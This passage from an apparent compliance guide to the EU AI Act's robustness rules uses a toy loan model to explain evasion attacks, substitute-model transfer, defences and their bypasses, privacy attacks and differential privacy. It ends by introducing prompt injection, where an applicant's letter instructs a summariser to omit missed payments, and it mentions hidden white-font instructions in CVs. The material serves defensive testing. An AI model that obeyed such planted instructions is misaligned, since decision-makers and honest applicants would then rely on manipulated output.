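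Suppose a similar model reads the 10,000 pixels of a scanned document, each between 0 (black) and 1 (white), and every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. If an attacker raises each pixel that has a positive weight by 0.01 and lowers each of the others by 0.01, z rises by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move z by about 0.01. A model can therefore work well on noisy scans and still be easy to fool, so testing it with random noise cannot replace testing it with an attack.

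Researchers usually write the search for the worst change as an optimisation problem:

maximise L(f(x + δ), y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here x is the original input, y the correct answer, f the model and L the loss. The attacker chooses the change δ, and ε limits its size. Two common measures of size are the L∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single value in x, and the L2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. In the document example, the L∞ norm is 0.01 and the L2 norm is 1. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2020) sets out another version, in which the attacker looks for the smallest change that causes a mistake. This gives the tester a distance for each input instead of a yes or no.

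For a form, a more realistic ε is the largest false change the lender would fail to catch. The limit used for images, a change too small for a person to notice, makes little sense here because applicants can type any income they like. If the lender's checks miss an extra €100 of income and one hidden loan, an applicant can add 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6 to z by lying. Anyone with a loan to hide and an honest score between about 0.69 and 0.8 could then get approved. The firm can count these people in its past applications without running an attack.

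The CEN-CENELEC draft standard prEN 18282 makes a similar distinction. It defines an adversarial example as an input with a "small perturbation", but its definition of model evasion has no size limit. Hiding a loan is evasion but arguably not an adversarial example, so a provider that tests only small changes would miss it.

### Full access, queries and substitute models

An attacker with full access to the model uses the same mathematics as training, but calculates how a small change in each input value, rather than each parameter, would affect the loss. The attacker changes the input to raise the loss, trims any change that exceeds the limit, and repeats.

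An attacker who can only send queries has to find the direction by trial and error. Exact scores make this easy, because each small change to the input shows up in the score. If the system returns only a yes or no, the attacker has to search for the point where the answer flips, which takes more queries. The lender's decision to withhold the score therefore slows this attack but does not prevent it.

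The attacker can also practise on a substitute, such as a model trained on similar data or the public model that the provider started from. Models trained for the same task tend to make similar mistakes, so an input that fools the substitute often fools the real system too, and the attacker needs to send the real system few queries or none. AESIA therefore advises providers to avoid widely used models where possible and to test their systems with examples built on other models. The testing advice applies to any model, but avoiding popular models has a drawback, because more people have tested them and published their weaknesses.

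### Digital and physical attacks

In a digital attack, the attacker controls the exact numbers that reach the model, for example by uploading an altered image file. In a physical attack, the attacker changes an object, which a camera or other sensor then records. The change has to work at different angles and distances and in different lighting, so it is usually larger and easier to see. AESIA's example is a T-shirt with a printed pattern that makes an attendance system mistake the wearer for someone else or fail to find them in its database.

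The T-shirt changes a small part of the image a great deal, so a limit on the change to each pixel does not describe it. To test for it, the provider has to print patterns and walk past the actual cameras. Scanned documents fall between this physical attack and a purely digital one. If the lender scans paper documents itself, the scanner will blur many fine pixel changes, but if it accepts uploaded files, those changes arrive intact.

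Text inputs can also be adversarial. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) includes "white-fonting" in its questions for providers. An applicant adds white text to the white background of a CV, which software can read but a recruiter cannot see. The hidden text may be keywords that raise the CV's ranking, which is a form of evasion, or instructions to a language model, which is prompt injection and needs other defences.

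### Adversarial training and its cost

Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training process:

minimise over θ the average of [ maximum of L(f(x + δ), y) over all ‖δ‖ ≤ ε ]

The inner problem is to find the worst change to each training example, and the outer problem is to adjust the parameters θ so that the model does as well as possible on the altered examples. In practice, an attack program only approximates the inner maximum. With ten attack steps for each training step, training takes roughly eleven times as long as ordinary training.

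RobustBench, a public benchmark, ranks defended image models by how often they are right under attack. The attacker knows the model completely, wants any wrong answer and may change each colour value in the image by up to a fixed limit. A limit of 8/255 allows a change of 8 of the 255 brightness steps, or about 3%. The table shows results from the April 2026 copy. It also gives averages for a harder task, which Bunzel (2026) calculated in *VanillaBench*.

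| Task | Limit | Model | Accuracy without an attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs, 10 classes) | 8/255 | Undefended | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | Adversarial training from 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | Best entry | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs, 100 classes) | 8/255 | Best entry | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet (larger photographs, 1,000 classes) | 4/255 | Average of 30 defended models | 73.12% | 46.69% |

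Models have improved considerably since 2018, but the best one still gets more than a quarter of these simple photographs wrong under attack. The figures also apply only to this kind of change. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), adversarial training does not carry over to other kinds of change and scales poorly to larger models.

The loss of ordinary accuracy is easy to understate. The best CIFAR-10 entry appears to lose only 1.1 percentage points against the undefended model, but its developers trained it with 300 million extra synthetic images, and the best undefended model in Bunzel's comparison reaches 99.5%. Bunzel matched 184 defended models with undefended ones of the same or a closely related design. The average loss was between 3.5 and 17.5 points, depending on the task and the type of change, and only two defended models were more accurate than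 their match.

These accuracy losses affect people who are not attacking the system. On CIFAR-10 with the 8/255 limit, the average loss was 7.6 points, or 76 more mistakes per 1,000 ordinary images. If a credit model lost as much accuracy, some of the extra mistakes would be wrongful refusals. The lender would probably do better to keep the more accurate model and check the documents. A provider that does use adversarial training should record the accuracy of the defended and undefended versions side by side, so that readers can see how much accuracy the defence loses.

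### Checks around the model

Many defences inspect the inputs instead of changing the model. AESIA recommends separate detectors trained to recognise adversarial examples, alarms for low-confidence answers and checks for inputs unlike anything in the training data. Checks for unusual inputs work well for forms, where the firm knows which values are plausible, but less well for images, since an adversarial photograph looks almost the same as a normal one. An attacker can evade confidence alarms by searching for an input that the model gets wrong with high confidence.

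AESIA also suggests keeping a history of inputs and checking it for extremely similar ones, to counter query-based attacks. If someone sends twenty applications that differ only by a few euros of income, the system can log them, then notify staff, and then block the sender. Limiting the number of queries per person also helps against these attacks. Neither measure stops an attacker who uses many identities or who has prepared the input on a substitute model.

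An ensemble combines several models, so an attacker has to fool most of them at once. Similar models share weaknesses, which makes this less protective than it seems. Ensembles can still offer a useful compromise between accuracy and robustness. One on RobustBench that mixes an accurate model with a robust one has an accuracy of 95.19% without an attack and 69.71% under attack. It is more accurate but less robust than the best single model.

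Human review works if the reviewer has information that the attacker did not control. A clerk who looks up debts in the credit register will find the hidden loan, but one who sees only the altered scan given to the model will see a normal payslip. Attackers can also overload reviewers. AESIA describes attacks that lower the system's confidence in correct answers. If every doubtful case goes to a clerk, an attacker can use this method to hide the real fraud among hundreds of harmless cases.

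### Randomized smoothing

The defences so far come without a guarantee. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, describe a method that provides one. The system makes many copies of an input, adds different random noise to each, runs them all through the model and returns the most common answer. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If the top answer has probability p_A and the runner-up p_B, no change with an L2 norm below R can alter the result, where

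R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. It turns a probability into a number of standard deviations, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1:

R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64

The proof covers even the worst model that would still give these probabilities. Changing the input by δ shifts every noisy copy by the same amount. Cohen and colleagues show that, with two classes, the top answer's probability can fall no lower than Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ). For a change of 0.5, this bound is Φ(1.28 − 1) = 0.61, so the answer still has a majority. For a change of 0.64, the bound falls to one half and the guarantee ends. The proof needs no assumptions about the model's internals, so the method can be used with very large networks.

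Nobody can calculate p_A exactly for such a network, so the system estimates it from samples. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per image and accepted a 0.1% chance of a false certificate. Certifying one ImageNet image took 110 seconds on a graphics card from 2018. An answer without a certificate needs far fewer copies. With 100, it took 0.15 seconds, but the system declined to answer for 12% of images because the vote was too close.

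| Certified radius | Correct and certified | Correct without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

A certified L2 radius of 0.64 covers only small changes to a whole picture. With colour values scaled from 0 to 1, it covers a change of up to 163 of 255 steps to a single value. If the change is spread evenly over all 150,528 values of a typical ImageNet picture, it covers less than half a step per value. An attacker who may change every value by 4 steps, as in the benchmark, can produce a change with an L2 norm of about 6.1, nearly ten times the certified radius.

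The guarantee also does not cover rotated images, patterned T-shirts or other changes with an L2 norm above R. Like the voting method against poisoning, smoothing can certify a wrong answer. An attacker may also be able to make the vote so close that the system declines to answer, even when the change is within the radius. If those cases go to a clerk, the risk estimates in the file should include the extra work.

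The loan model's formula gives the exact distance from any applicant to the approval line, so no noise is needed. For the refused applicant, the distance is 0.345. The shortest route to approval is €309 more income and 0.15 fewer loans, which is impossible because the number of loans must be whole. A certificate based on this distance would be correct but useless, and the firm learns more from its count of people who could cheat their way past the checks.

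### Why published defences keep failing

Many defences that looked strong in their own papers failed when someone designed an attack specifically against them. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* describes three cases. One team evaded ten methods for detecting adversarial examples. Another bypassed seven of nine defences from a 2018 conference, and a later team broke all thirteen defences it examined from 2018 to 2020.

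The seven defences from 2018 had a common weakness, known as obfuscated gradients. Most attacks follow the slope of the loss. If a defence rounds every pixel to one of a few levels, a tiny change usually has no effect, so the slope is zero and the attack stops. The adversarial examples still exist, and an attacker who knows about the rounding can find them by replacing it with a smooth approximation. AESIA's list of measures includes defensive distillation, which trains a second model on the outputs of the first and also tends to flatten the slope. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner showed in 2016 how to get around it, so a provider should not rely on it alone.

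RobustBench reduces the problem by testing every model with AutoAttack, a fixed set of attacks with and without access to the model's internals. Three defences published in 2019 and 2020 keep less than 1% accuracy under this test. But a fixed set can miss weaknesses. One model's accuracy fell from 71.28% to 64.20% when testers tried examples built on the simpler model it extends. Another fell from 75.28% to 73.10% under an attack adapted to it, and lost first place. The benchmark's maintainers therefore also invite adaptive attacks, though they note that these take a lot of time and that nobody can standardise them.

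*Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (2026) examines defences that add spare answer classes as decoys. Standard attacks push inputs towards the decoys, which does the defender no harm, so tests that rely on these attacks overestimate the system's robustness. For language models, *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that human attackers often outperform automated ones, so a provider that runs only automated tests may miss the most effective attacks.

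### What a robustness test should record

A single figure such as "96% robust" is almost worthless without the attack behind it. Suppose the loan firm adds a model that reads monthly income from uploaded payslips. With invented results, its test record might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| What the firm tested | Payslip reader 1.2 together with its input checks, as the lender will run them |
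| Attacker | An applicant who knows the model and the checks in full |
| Goal | The reader returns an income at least €300 too high |
| Allowed changes | Up to 8 of 255 brightness steps per pixel, in an uploaded file |
| Attacks | A standard set; one written against the input checks; one with queries only; examples built on a public text-reading model |
| Effort | 500 payslips, five random starts each; two testers for ten days |
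| Threshold, set beforehand | No more than 5% of payslips misread in the attacker's favour by any of the attacks |
| Accuracy without an attack | 99.0%; 99.4% for the undefended version |
| Results | Standard set 3%, tailored attack 22%, queries only 1%, public model 4%; 24% for at least one attack; the test fails |
| Check on the test itself | Success reaches 100% when testers remove the size limit |
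| Action | The lender confirms income with the employer or bank before approval; new test in version 1.3 |
| Not tested | Forged payslips that look genuine to a person; photographs of payslips |

The overall result counts a payslip as broken if any attack succeeds, because a real attacker needs only one that works. The standard set alone would have produced a pass. The check without a size limit is meant to catch a faulty test. An attacker who can replace the whole image should always succeed, so a success rate below 100% would mean the attack program is not working properly. It also suggests a fault if the query-only attack beats the attacks with full access, since an attacker with full access can do everything that one with only queries can.

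The firm should also keep the code and settings of the tailored attack. Without them, nobody can repeat the test on the next version, and an auditor cannot tell whether the testers made a serious attempt.

### Attacks on time and computing power

Some attackers want the model to answer slowly or not at all. Ordinary denial-of-service attacks flood a server with requests. AESIA describes AI-specific versions that need only a few requests, because each one takes an unusual amount of computation. Other attacks exhaust a different resource, for example by making the system create so many files that the operating system fails.

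How much an attacker can gain depends on the type of model. The loan model does the same three-parameter calculation for everyone, so no applicant can make it slower. A language model writes one token at a time, and a request that leads to a very long answer takes far more computation than a typical one. Some networks save time by stopping early when their confidence score is high, and an attacker can craft inputs that keep the score low. An agent may call tools repeatedly in a loop.

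Limiting the number of requests is a weak defence against overload attacks. Suppose the payslip reader normally takes 0.2 seconds per file, but takes 20 seconds for a file with hundreds of dense pages. Three such files a minute would keep one server fully busy, and a limit of ten requests a minute would not block them. The firm should instead limit file size, page count, output length and computing time per request, and cap each user's total computing time.

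Defences against adversarial inputs can make overload attacks easier. For example, randomized smoothing with 100 noisy copies of each input multiplies the computation for every request by 100. The file should therefore state how each defence affects processing time as well as accuracy.

The general rule in Article 15(5) covers attempts to alter a system's "performance" as well as its outputs, as the European Commission's page shows, although overload attacks are not among the five threats the article names. Article 15(4) also mentions backup and fail-safe plans. The provider has to decide what happens to people while the system is down. If credit applications that time out count as refusals, an attacker can deny credit to everyone in the queue. If they count as approvals, fraudsters have a reason to cause timeouts. Sending these applications to a clerk avoids both problems if there are enough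 clerks to handle them.

*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) lists stress testing with extreme loads and unusual inputs, and controlled fault injection, in which engineers deliberately break parts of a realistic copy of the system. A useful record of these tests includes the typical and worst computing time per request, the load at which the system started to fail, what applicants saw at that point and how long recovery took.

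### What counts as a model flaw

"Model flaws" is the vaguest of the five threats in Article 15(5), and the Act does not define it. The Commission's 2021 proposal, quoted in *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023), listed only data poisoning, adversarial examples and model flaws. Lawmakers later added model poisoning and confidentiality attacks, so the term now has less to cover than it originally did.

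It also does not fit the rest of the list, because poisoning and evasion are attacks, while a flaw is a property of the system and exists whether or not anyone exploits it. *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026) resolves this by listing the "exploitation of model flaws" as a source of risk, separate from insufficient accuracy and lack of robustness. That reading fits the purpose of Article 15(5). Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) explain in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* that Article 15(5) deals with deliberate attacks and Article 15(4) with unintentional errors and faults.

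AESIA divides flaws into defects in the model and defects in how developers build it into the wider system. Model defects include design errors, incomplete or biased training data and badly chosen training settings. Integration defects include wrong configurations, insecure software libraries and installation mistakes.

The loan model has a defect of the first kind. Its formula lets a high income make up for any number of debts, so an applicant with €13,000 a month and 20 existing loans gets z = 2 and a score of 0.88. If nobody in the past data had more than five loans, the accuracy tests would not reveal this. An honest applicant might receive a loan they cannot repay, which is an error under Article 15(4). If a gang learns that a forged high income overrides all debts, the same defect becomes a vulnerability under Article 15(5).

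A defect of the second kind might be a web form that accepts yearly income but sometimes fails to convert it to a monthly figure. Someone who earns €36,000 a year then appears to earn that much every month, and the lender approves them regardless of their debts. The model works as its developers intended, so testing it alone would not find the problem.

The firm can look for such flaws by testing extreme and unusual combinations of inputs and checking that the outputs change in a sensible direction. For example, more existing loans should never raise a score. AESIA also wants providers to research known weaknesses in their type of model, list them in the threat analysis and document what they have done about each one.

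The categories still overlap, because one could call any weakness to adversarial examples a flaw. In its attendance example, AESIA lists the T-shirt attack under model defects, although it covers evasion in a separate chapter. The simplest rule is to use the Act's more specific heading where there is one, keep "model flaws" for the rest, and add a cross-reference where a reader might look under the other heading.

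The distinction also affects the response. After an attack, the firm can block the attacker, but a flaw remains open to the next person until someone fixes it. The flaw may also have harmed people who did nothing wrong. Even if the firm finds the conversion error in its own audit and sees no sign that anyone has exploited it, the firm still has to correct the form and review past decisions to find the borrowers who received loans they could not afford.

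## Attacks that extract training data or copy the model

A system can leak sensitive information even if all its decisions are correct. CEN-CENELEC define a confidentiality attack as one that extracts, infers or reconstructs sensitive information about the training data, the parameters or proprietary behaviour such as system prompts. The provider can't take back leaked information, and may never notice the leak because the system keeps working and no applicant complains.

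The loan model reduces 50,000 records to three numbers, so it reveals little about most borrowers. But suppose the firm adds a language model that summarises applicants' letters explaining missed payments, and fine-tunes it on 8,000 old letters, many of which mention illness or divorce.

### What each attack reveals

Membership inference tells an attacker whether a particular letter was in the training data. Here that alone would harm the letter's writer, because only people who had missed payments wrote one. According to *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025), Shokri and colleagues introduced the attack using "shadow models", which imitate the target model. They trained these with and without a given record and compared the outputs. The comparison can reveal membership because models tend to be slightly more confident about examples they were trained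 on.

Reconstruction, or inversion, recovers the content of training data. The loan model shows an extreme case. When training has made the loss as small as possible, the prediction errors balance out over all the borrowers:

Σ(p − y) = 0, Σ(p − y)x₁ = 0, Σ(p − y)x₂ = 0

Here y is 1 for a borrower who repaid and 0 for one who defaulted. Someone who has the exact parameters and every record but one can add up the three sums for the known records. Suppose the results are 0.27, 0.81 and 0.54. The missing borrower must contribute −0.27, −0.81 and −0.54, so their income is 0.81 / 0.27 = 3 thousand euros a month and they have 0.54 / 0.27 = 2 loans. Their error is negative, so they repaid. Hardly any attacker knows 49,999 of 50,000 records, and those who know less get vaguer results, such as the characteristics of a typical defaulter.

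In verbatim extraction, the attacker gets a language model to repeat passages of its training text. The usual test gives the model the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage known to be in its training text and checks whether it produces the other 50 exactly (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026, *Extracting books from production language models*).

In model extraction, an attacker copies a model without needing its original parameters. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares attacks in which the attacker collects a model's answers and trains a smaller model on them.

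AESIA also includes side-channel attacks, which use physical traces such as response times or power consumption. Defences that only restrict the model's answers do not stop these attacks.

### How a copy helps an attacker prepare evasion

The lender tells applicants only whether it has approved the loan, but a fraudster can still find the income cut-off by halving the possible range with each application. Ten applications narrow a range of €10,000 to about €10. The cut-off is €2,386 a month for an applicant with no existing loans. With another ten applications, the fraudster finds that it is €3,386 for an applicant with two loans, so each loan raises the cut-off by €500. The fraudster can now calculate what any applicant must falsely claim to be approved, without knowing the exact values of b, w₁ and w₂.

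From then on, the lender receives no near-identical inputs for its check to detect. The risk register's entry for model extraction should refer to the entry for evasion, because a successful copy makes evasion more likely.

### Why average accuracy misleads

Suppose a tester has 1,000 letters from the training data ("members") and 1,000 similar letters that were not in it. Attack A recognises 20 members with certainty and guesses at random for the other 1,980 letters, so on average it is right about 1,010 of the 2,000, or 50.5%. Attack B is right about 60% of the letters in each group. Accuracy understates the harm from A, which exposes 20 people beyond doubt. B is more accurate, but 400 of the 1,000 letters it flags were never in the training data.

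The better measure is the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate, meaning the share of members an attack correctly flags when it may wrongly flag only, say, 1% of non-members. Here, that limit allows ten false flags. If the tester randomly discards uncertain flags until ten false ones remain, A still identifies about 30 members and B about 15.

Researchers also report the AUC, the probability that an attack scores a random member higher than a random non-member. Guessing gives 0.5. The AUC has the same weakness as accuracy because it averages over all error rates, including rates too high for an attacker to trust the result.

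### What tests on language models have found

For *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 models of up to 1 billion parameters to see how strong membership inference attacks could get. When each model was trained once on the amount of text recommended for its size, as is common in large training runs, the attack's AUC stayed below 0.7. The AUC reached 0.753 for one model trained once on about a seventh of the recommended amount. When the team halved the data for another model and trained on it twice, the AUC rose from 0.620 to 0.744.

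Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, repeated the last stage of pretraining of OLMo 2 1B, an open language model, with thousands of extra documents. They paired similar documents and randomly chose one from each pair to include. They used the developers' original run, which lacked only these documents, as a "twin" for comparison, but no real attacker has such a twin.

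The next table adds results on fine-tuned models from Ilić, Cvejoski and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Signature of Memorization in Autoregressive Language Models*.

| Study | Training | What the attacker has besides the target | Members caught at a 1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banaei and colleagues | Mixed documents, seen once | Nothing | At most 1.6% |
| Banaei and colleagues | Mixed documents, seen once | The twin | 3.8% |
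| Banaei and colleagues | Scientific papers, seen four times | The twin | 41% |
| Banaei and colleagues | Scientific papers, seen eight times | The twin | 79% |
| Ilić and colleagues | Fine-tuning | The model before fine-tuning | 37.5% on average |

The figures for repeated papers are rough because each is based on about 100 pairs. Even a good rate can mislead when few candidates are members. At a rate of 3.8%, if only 0.2% of candidates are members, more than 99 in 100 flagged documents are false alarms.

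Some older studies reported much stronger attacks on pretrained models, with an AUC of around 0.8. Many of them used documents published after the training cut-off as non-members, so an attack could succeed simply by recognising newer text. Banaei and colleagues cite work in which classifiers with no access to the model beat the published attacks on such data. The remaining differences have more to do with how the models are trained. A single document among billions has little effect on a model, but repetition increases that effect. In fine-tuning, the dataset is usually small and the attacker can often download the original model for comparison.

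The reassuring results therefore apply mostly to pretraining. Providers of high-risk systems are more likely to use their sensitive data for fine-tuning, where the attacks work far better. But the attack by Ilić and colleagues needs the model's scores for every possible next token, which many services don't release.

A collection of documents is also much easier to detect than a single document. With the twin, Banaei and colleagues needed only 13 matched pairs for an 80% chance of detecting that a set of documents was in the training data. A rival therefore has a better chance of finding out whether the firm trained on a certain broker's clients than whether it trained on one client.

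Extraction results vary even more. Ahmed and colleagues tested four commercial models in August and September 2025. In the best runs, they recovered 95.8% of the first Harry Potter book nearly word for word from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. They first had to bypass the safeguards of Claude and GPT-4.1. Most of their experiments with other books recovered 10% or less. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) found the same variation in models with public weights. Repetition probably explains much of this variation, because passages from famous books appear all over the web.

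A test that counts only exact matches will miss some leaks. In one example from *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026), the estimated probability was zero for an exact copy but 0.86 for a copy with up to five small edits.

The firm should test for both membership inference and extraction, because a model that scores low on one test may still be vulnerable to the other attack. Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between the two, although *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey, describes them as parts of a continuum. Of the 1,000 examples that Hayes and colleagues' attack rated most likely to be in the training data, 713 were, yet even the easiest of these would have taken about 230,000 attempts to extract.

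### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any single record can affect the trained model. *Revisiting Membership Inference Under Realistic Assumptions* (2020) gives the standard definition. A randomised training method M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any datasets S and S′ that differ by one record and any set O of possible results,

Pr[M(S) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(S′) ∈ O] + δ

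Suppose S contains Ana's letter and S′ does not. An attacker examines the finished model and says whether the letter was in the training data. Let O be all the models that would make the attacker say yes. If the letter was in the data, the probability of a yes is the one on the left, which is the true-positive rate (TPR). If it was not, the probability of a yes is the one on the right, the false-positive rate (FPR). Therefore

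TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ

Under differential privacy with ε = 1, an attack with a false-positive rate of 1% can correctly identify at most 2.7% of the training records, plus δ. This limit holds even if the attacker knows the training method, the model's parameters and every other record, as the attacker who reconstructed the missing borrower did.

Swapping S and S′ gives a second limit, 1 − FPR ≤ e^ε × (1 − TPR) + δ, which matters when ε is large. If δ is small enough to ignore, the two together allow the following at a false-positive rate of 1%:

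| ε | Highest possible true-positive rate |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1% |
| 1 | 2.7% |
| 2 | 7.4% |
| 4 | 54.6% |
| 8 | 99.97% |

δ allows for rare failures. A method that published one of 50,000 records at random would satisfy the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/50,000, so δ should be far smaller than one divided by the number of records.

In practice, the training program caps each record's influence on every update and adds random noise. The *privacy budget* is the total ε that the provider allows, and each retraining uses part of it. Under the simplest accounting, twelve monthly models trained on the same records, each with ε = 1, use a total of ε = 12. The guarantee also depends on what counts as a record. If ε = 1 applies to one letter and Ana wrote five, the guarantee for Ana is only ε = 5, which would allow an attack to succeed 99.3% of the time, as the table above shows.

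The calculated ε also depends on the accounting method. *That which we call private* (Erlingsson, Mironov and colleagues, 2019) calculated ε for one model in three ways and got 125, 12.3 and 1. All three are upper limits for the same model and differ only in precision. The paper also found that real attacks can fall far short of the limit. For a model with a calculated ε of 10, the attack it tested proved only that the true value was at least 0.04.

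A tester can use attacks to check the ε a provider claims. If the provider claims ε = 1 but an attack reliably identifies 10% of members at a 1% false-positive rate, e^ε must be at least 10 (ignoring δ), so ε is at least 2.3 and the claim is false. A failed attack does not prove the claim, because a better attack might succeed. Some vendors promise more than the mathematics supports. NIST gives the example of a vendor who guarantees that nobody can be re-identified, and in 2025 it published guidelines for evaluating such claims.

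### The cost in accuracy

Google trained VaultGemma, a language model with 1 billion parameters, entirely with differential privacy (ε ≤ 2). Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025), in *VaultGemma*, compare it with a non-private model of similar size:

| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B |
|---|---|---|
| Easy science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8% | 71.3% |
| Choosing the right continuation (HellaSwag) | 39.1% | 61.0% |
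| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 11.2% | 39.8% |

Some of the gap may come from Gemma 3's newer training recipe. The team says VaultGemma performs about as well as non-private models from five years earlier, but they detected no memorisation when they tested it on about a million training samples. The privacy guarantee applies to each sequence of 1,024 tokens, so it is weaker for a document that appears several times or fills several sequences.

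Private fine-tuning takes less compute but protects only the fine-tuning data. It can also make a model's output less factually accurate. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an older model on Wikipedia articles and checked the statements it generated about AI topics. On average, 37.7% were correct after ordinary fine-tuning, 33.8% with ε = 16 and 31.6% with ε = 8. The model had scored 32.9% before fine-tuning, so training at ε = 8 had apparently taught it nothing useful about these topics.

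This is a serious drawback for the letter summariser, because a false summary could lead the firm to wrongly refuse someone a loan. The loan model should lose much less accuracy, since it learns only three parameters from 50,000 records. The firm could reasonably use differential privacy for the loan model but not for the summariser.

### Weaker defences

Most providers will rely on measures without a guarantee:

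| Defence | What it makes harder | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Coarser outputs | Attacks that need exact scores or token probabilities | Twenty yes-or-no answers reveal the loan model's cut-offs; the book extractions used only text |
| Query limits | Copying in bulk from one account | Several accounts, or attacks that need few queries |
| Deduplication | Memorisation of repeated text | Letters that appear once, near-copies, and several passes over the same data |
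| Watermarking | Denying that a rival model is a copy | The copying itself; there is no room for a watermark in a yes or no |
| Access control | Theft of the weights by outsiders | Staff, stolen passwords, and the lender's own copy of the loan model |

Liu and colleagues tested several such defences for language models. Two detectors detected an attack that generated its own follow-up questions, but largely missed one that sent ordinary queries from a fixed list. Watermark-like signals in the answers often did not carry over to the copy. Paraphrasing the answers before training the copy on them weakened one of these signals, but also made the copy a worse imitation.

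The evidence on query limits is harder to interpret. For the simplest attack, the copy was about as accurate after 100 queries as after 10,000. Either a limit would have to be very low to help, or the small model could already answer most of the questions correctly before training. The main comparison does not include the small model's score before training, so it cannot show which explanation is right.

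### What to record

For the letter summariser, the entry might look like this, with invented results:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Training data | 8,000 letters; many describe illness, divorce or debt |
| What a leak would reveal | Membership: that someone missed payments. Extraction: the reasons |
| Output detail exposed | The lender's staff see only summaries; six engineers at the firm can see token probabilities |
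| Copies of the weights | On the firm's server only |
| Privacy budget | None. A trial with ε = 4 and δ = 10⁻⁷ per applicant raised the share of faulty summaries from 4% to 9% |
| Membership test | Developers picked 2,000 letters and kept a random half out of training; the tester also had the model before fine-tuning |
| Threshold, set beforehand | At most 3% of members caught at a 1% false-positive rate |
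| Results | 31% with token probabilities, which fails; 2% with summaries only |
| Extraction test | Given the first half of 1,000 training letters, the model completed three almost word for word |
| Action | Remove names and account numbers from the letters, retrain from the original model with fewer passes, and restrict access to token probabilities |
| Not tested | Response times; whether an attacker could detect one broker's whole client list |

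The random split matters because, if the developers had used newer letters as non-members, the attack might only have learned to tell old letters from new ones. The number of non-members also matters, because a 1% false-positive rate means ten letters out of 1,000 but would mean only one out of 100, and a single unusual letter could then decide the result.

If a provider uses differential privacy, the entry should also give the accounting method, what counts as one record and how much of the privacy budget earlier model versions have used.

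### Overlap with the data-protection impact assessment

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, requires a data-protection impact assessment before any use of personal data that is likely to pose a high risk to people. Automated credit scoring normally qualifies. The controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data, must carry out the assessment. The lender is the controller for loan decisions, but the software firm is probably the controller for the training if it uses the letters to build its own product.

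Both this assessment and the AI Act file describe the data, who has access to it, how it could leak and what protects it. The firm can write that material once and refer to it, and can use the membership and extraction tests as evidence in both. Under the AI Act, the lender is expected to draw on the provider's instructions for use, so the instructions should include the test results that affect the lender's own assessment.

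The GDPR assessment also covers whether the processing is necessary and proportionate, which a security analysis can easily omit. If invented letters would train the summariser just as well, the firm has no good reason to use real ones, and using invented letters would remove most of the risk.

The test results can change the legal status of the model. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data-protection authorities, concluded that a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of obtaining personal data from it is insignificant. The firm would struggle to argue this after the model reproduced three letters almost word for word. It should then treat the weights as personal data, and a theft of them might be a personal-data breach, which has its own notification rules.

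### Keeping the file from attackers

A thorough file is useful to an attacker because it shows which attacks worked, what the detectors don't flag and what nobody has tested. An authority needs the same details to judge the system. Article 78 of the AI Act requires authorities and notified bodies to protect confidential information they receive, but the firm must still protect its own copy for ten years.

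Splitting the file is better than leaving out the failed tests, which would make it misleading. The main document gives the findings, pass thresholds and decisions, while a restricted annex holds the attack code, detector settings and inputs that got through. The main document also lists the annex's digital fingerprint, so an auditor can confirm that nobody has altered the annex since the test. The lender's instructions list the threats and the lender's own tasks but leave out the detector settings.

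The firm can publish its ε, because the differential privacy guarantee holds even against attackers who know the value. Detector settings are worth hiding, but the defence should not depend on keeping them secret.

The three letters completed in the extraction test contain personal data, so pasting them into the report would create a new leak. The report needs only the number of letters and a reference to each one. The text can stay in the store where the firm keeps the originals.

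## Prompt injection in systems built on language models

The loan firm's letter summariser reads text written by loan applicants. An applicant could add a sentence instructing the model to leave out their missed payments. If the model follows the instruction, the lender bases its decision on a summary that the applicant has influenced.

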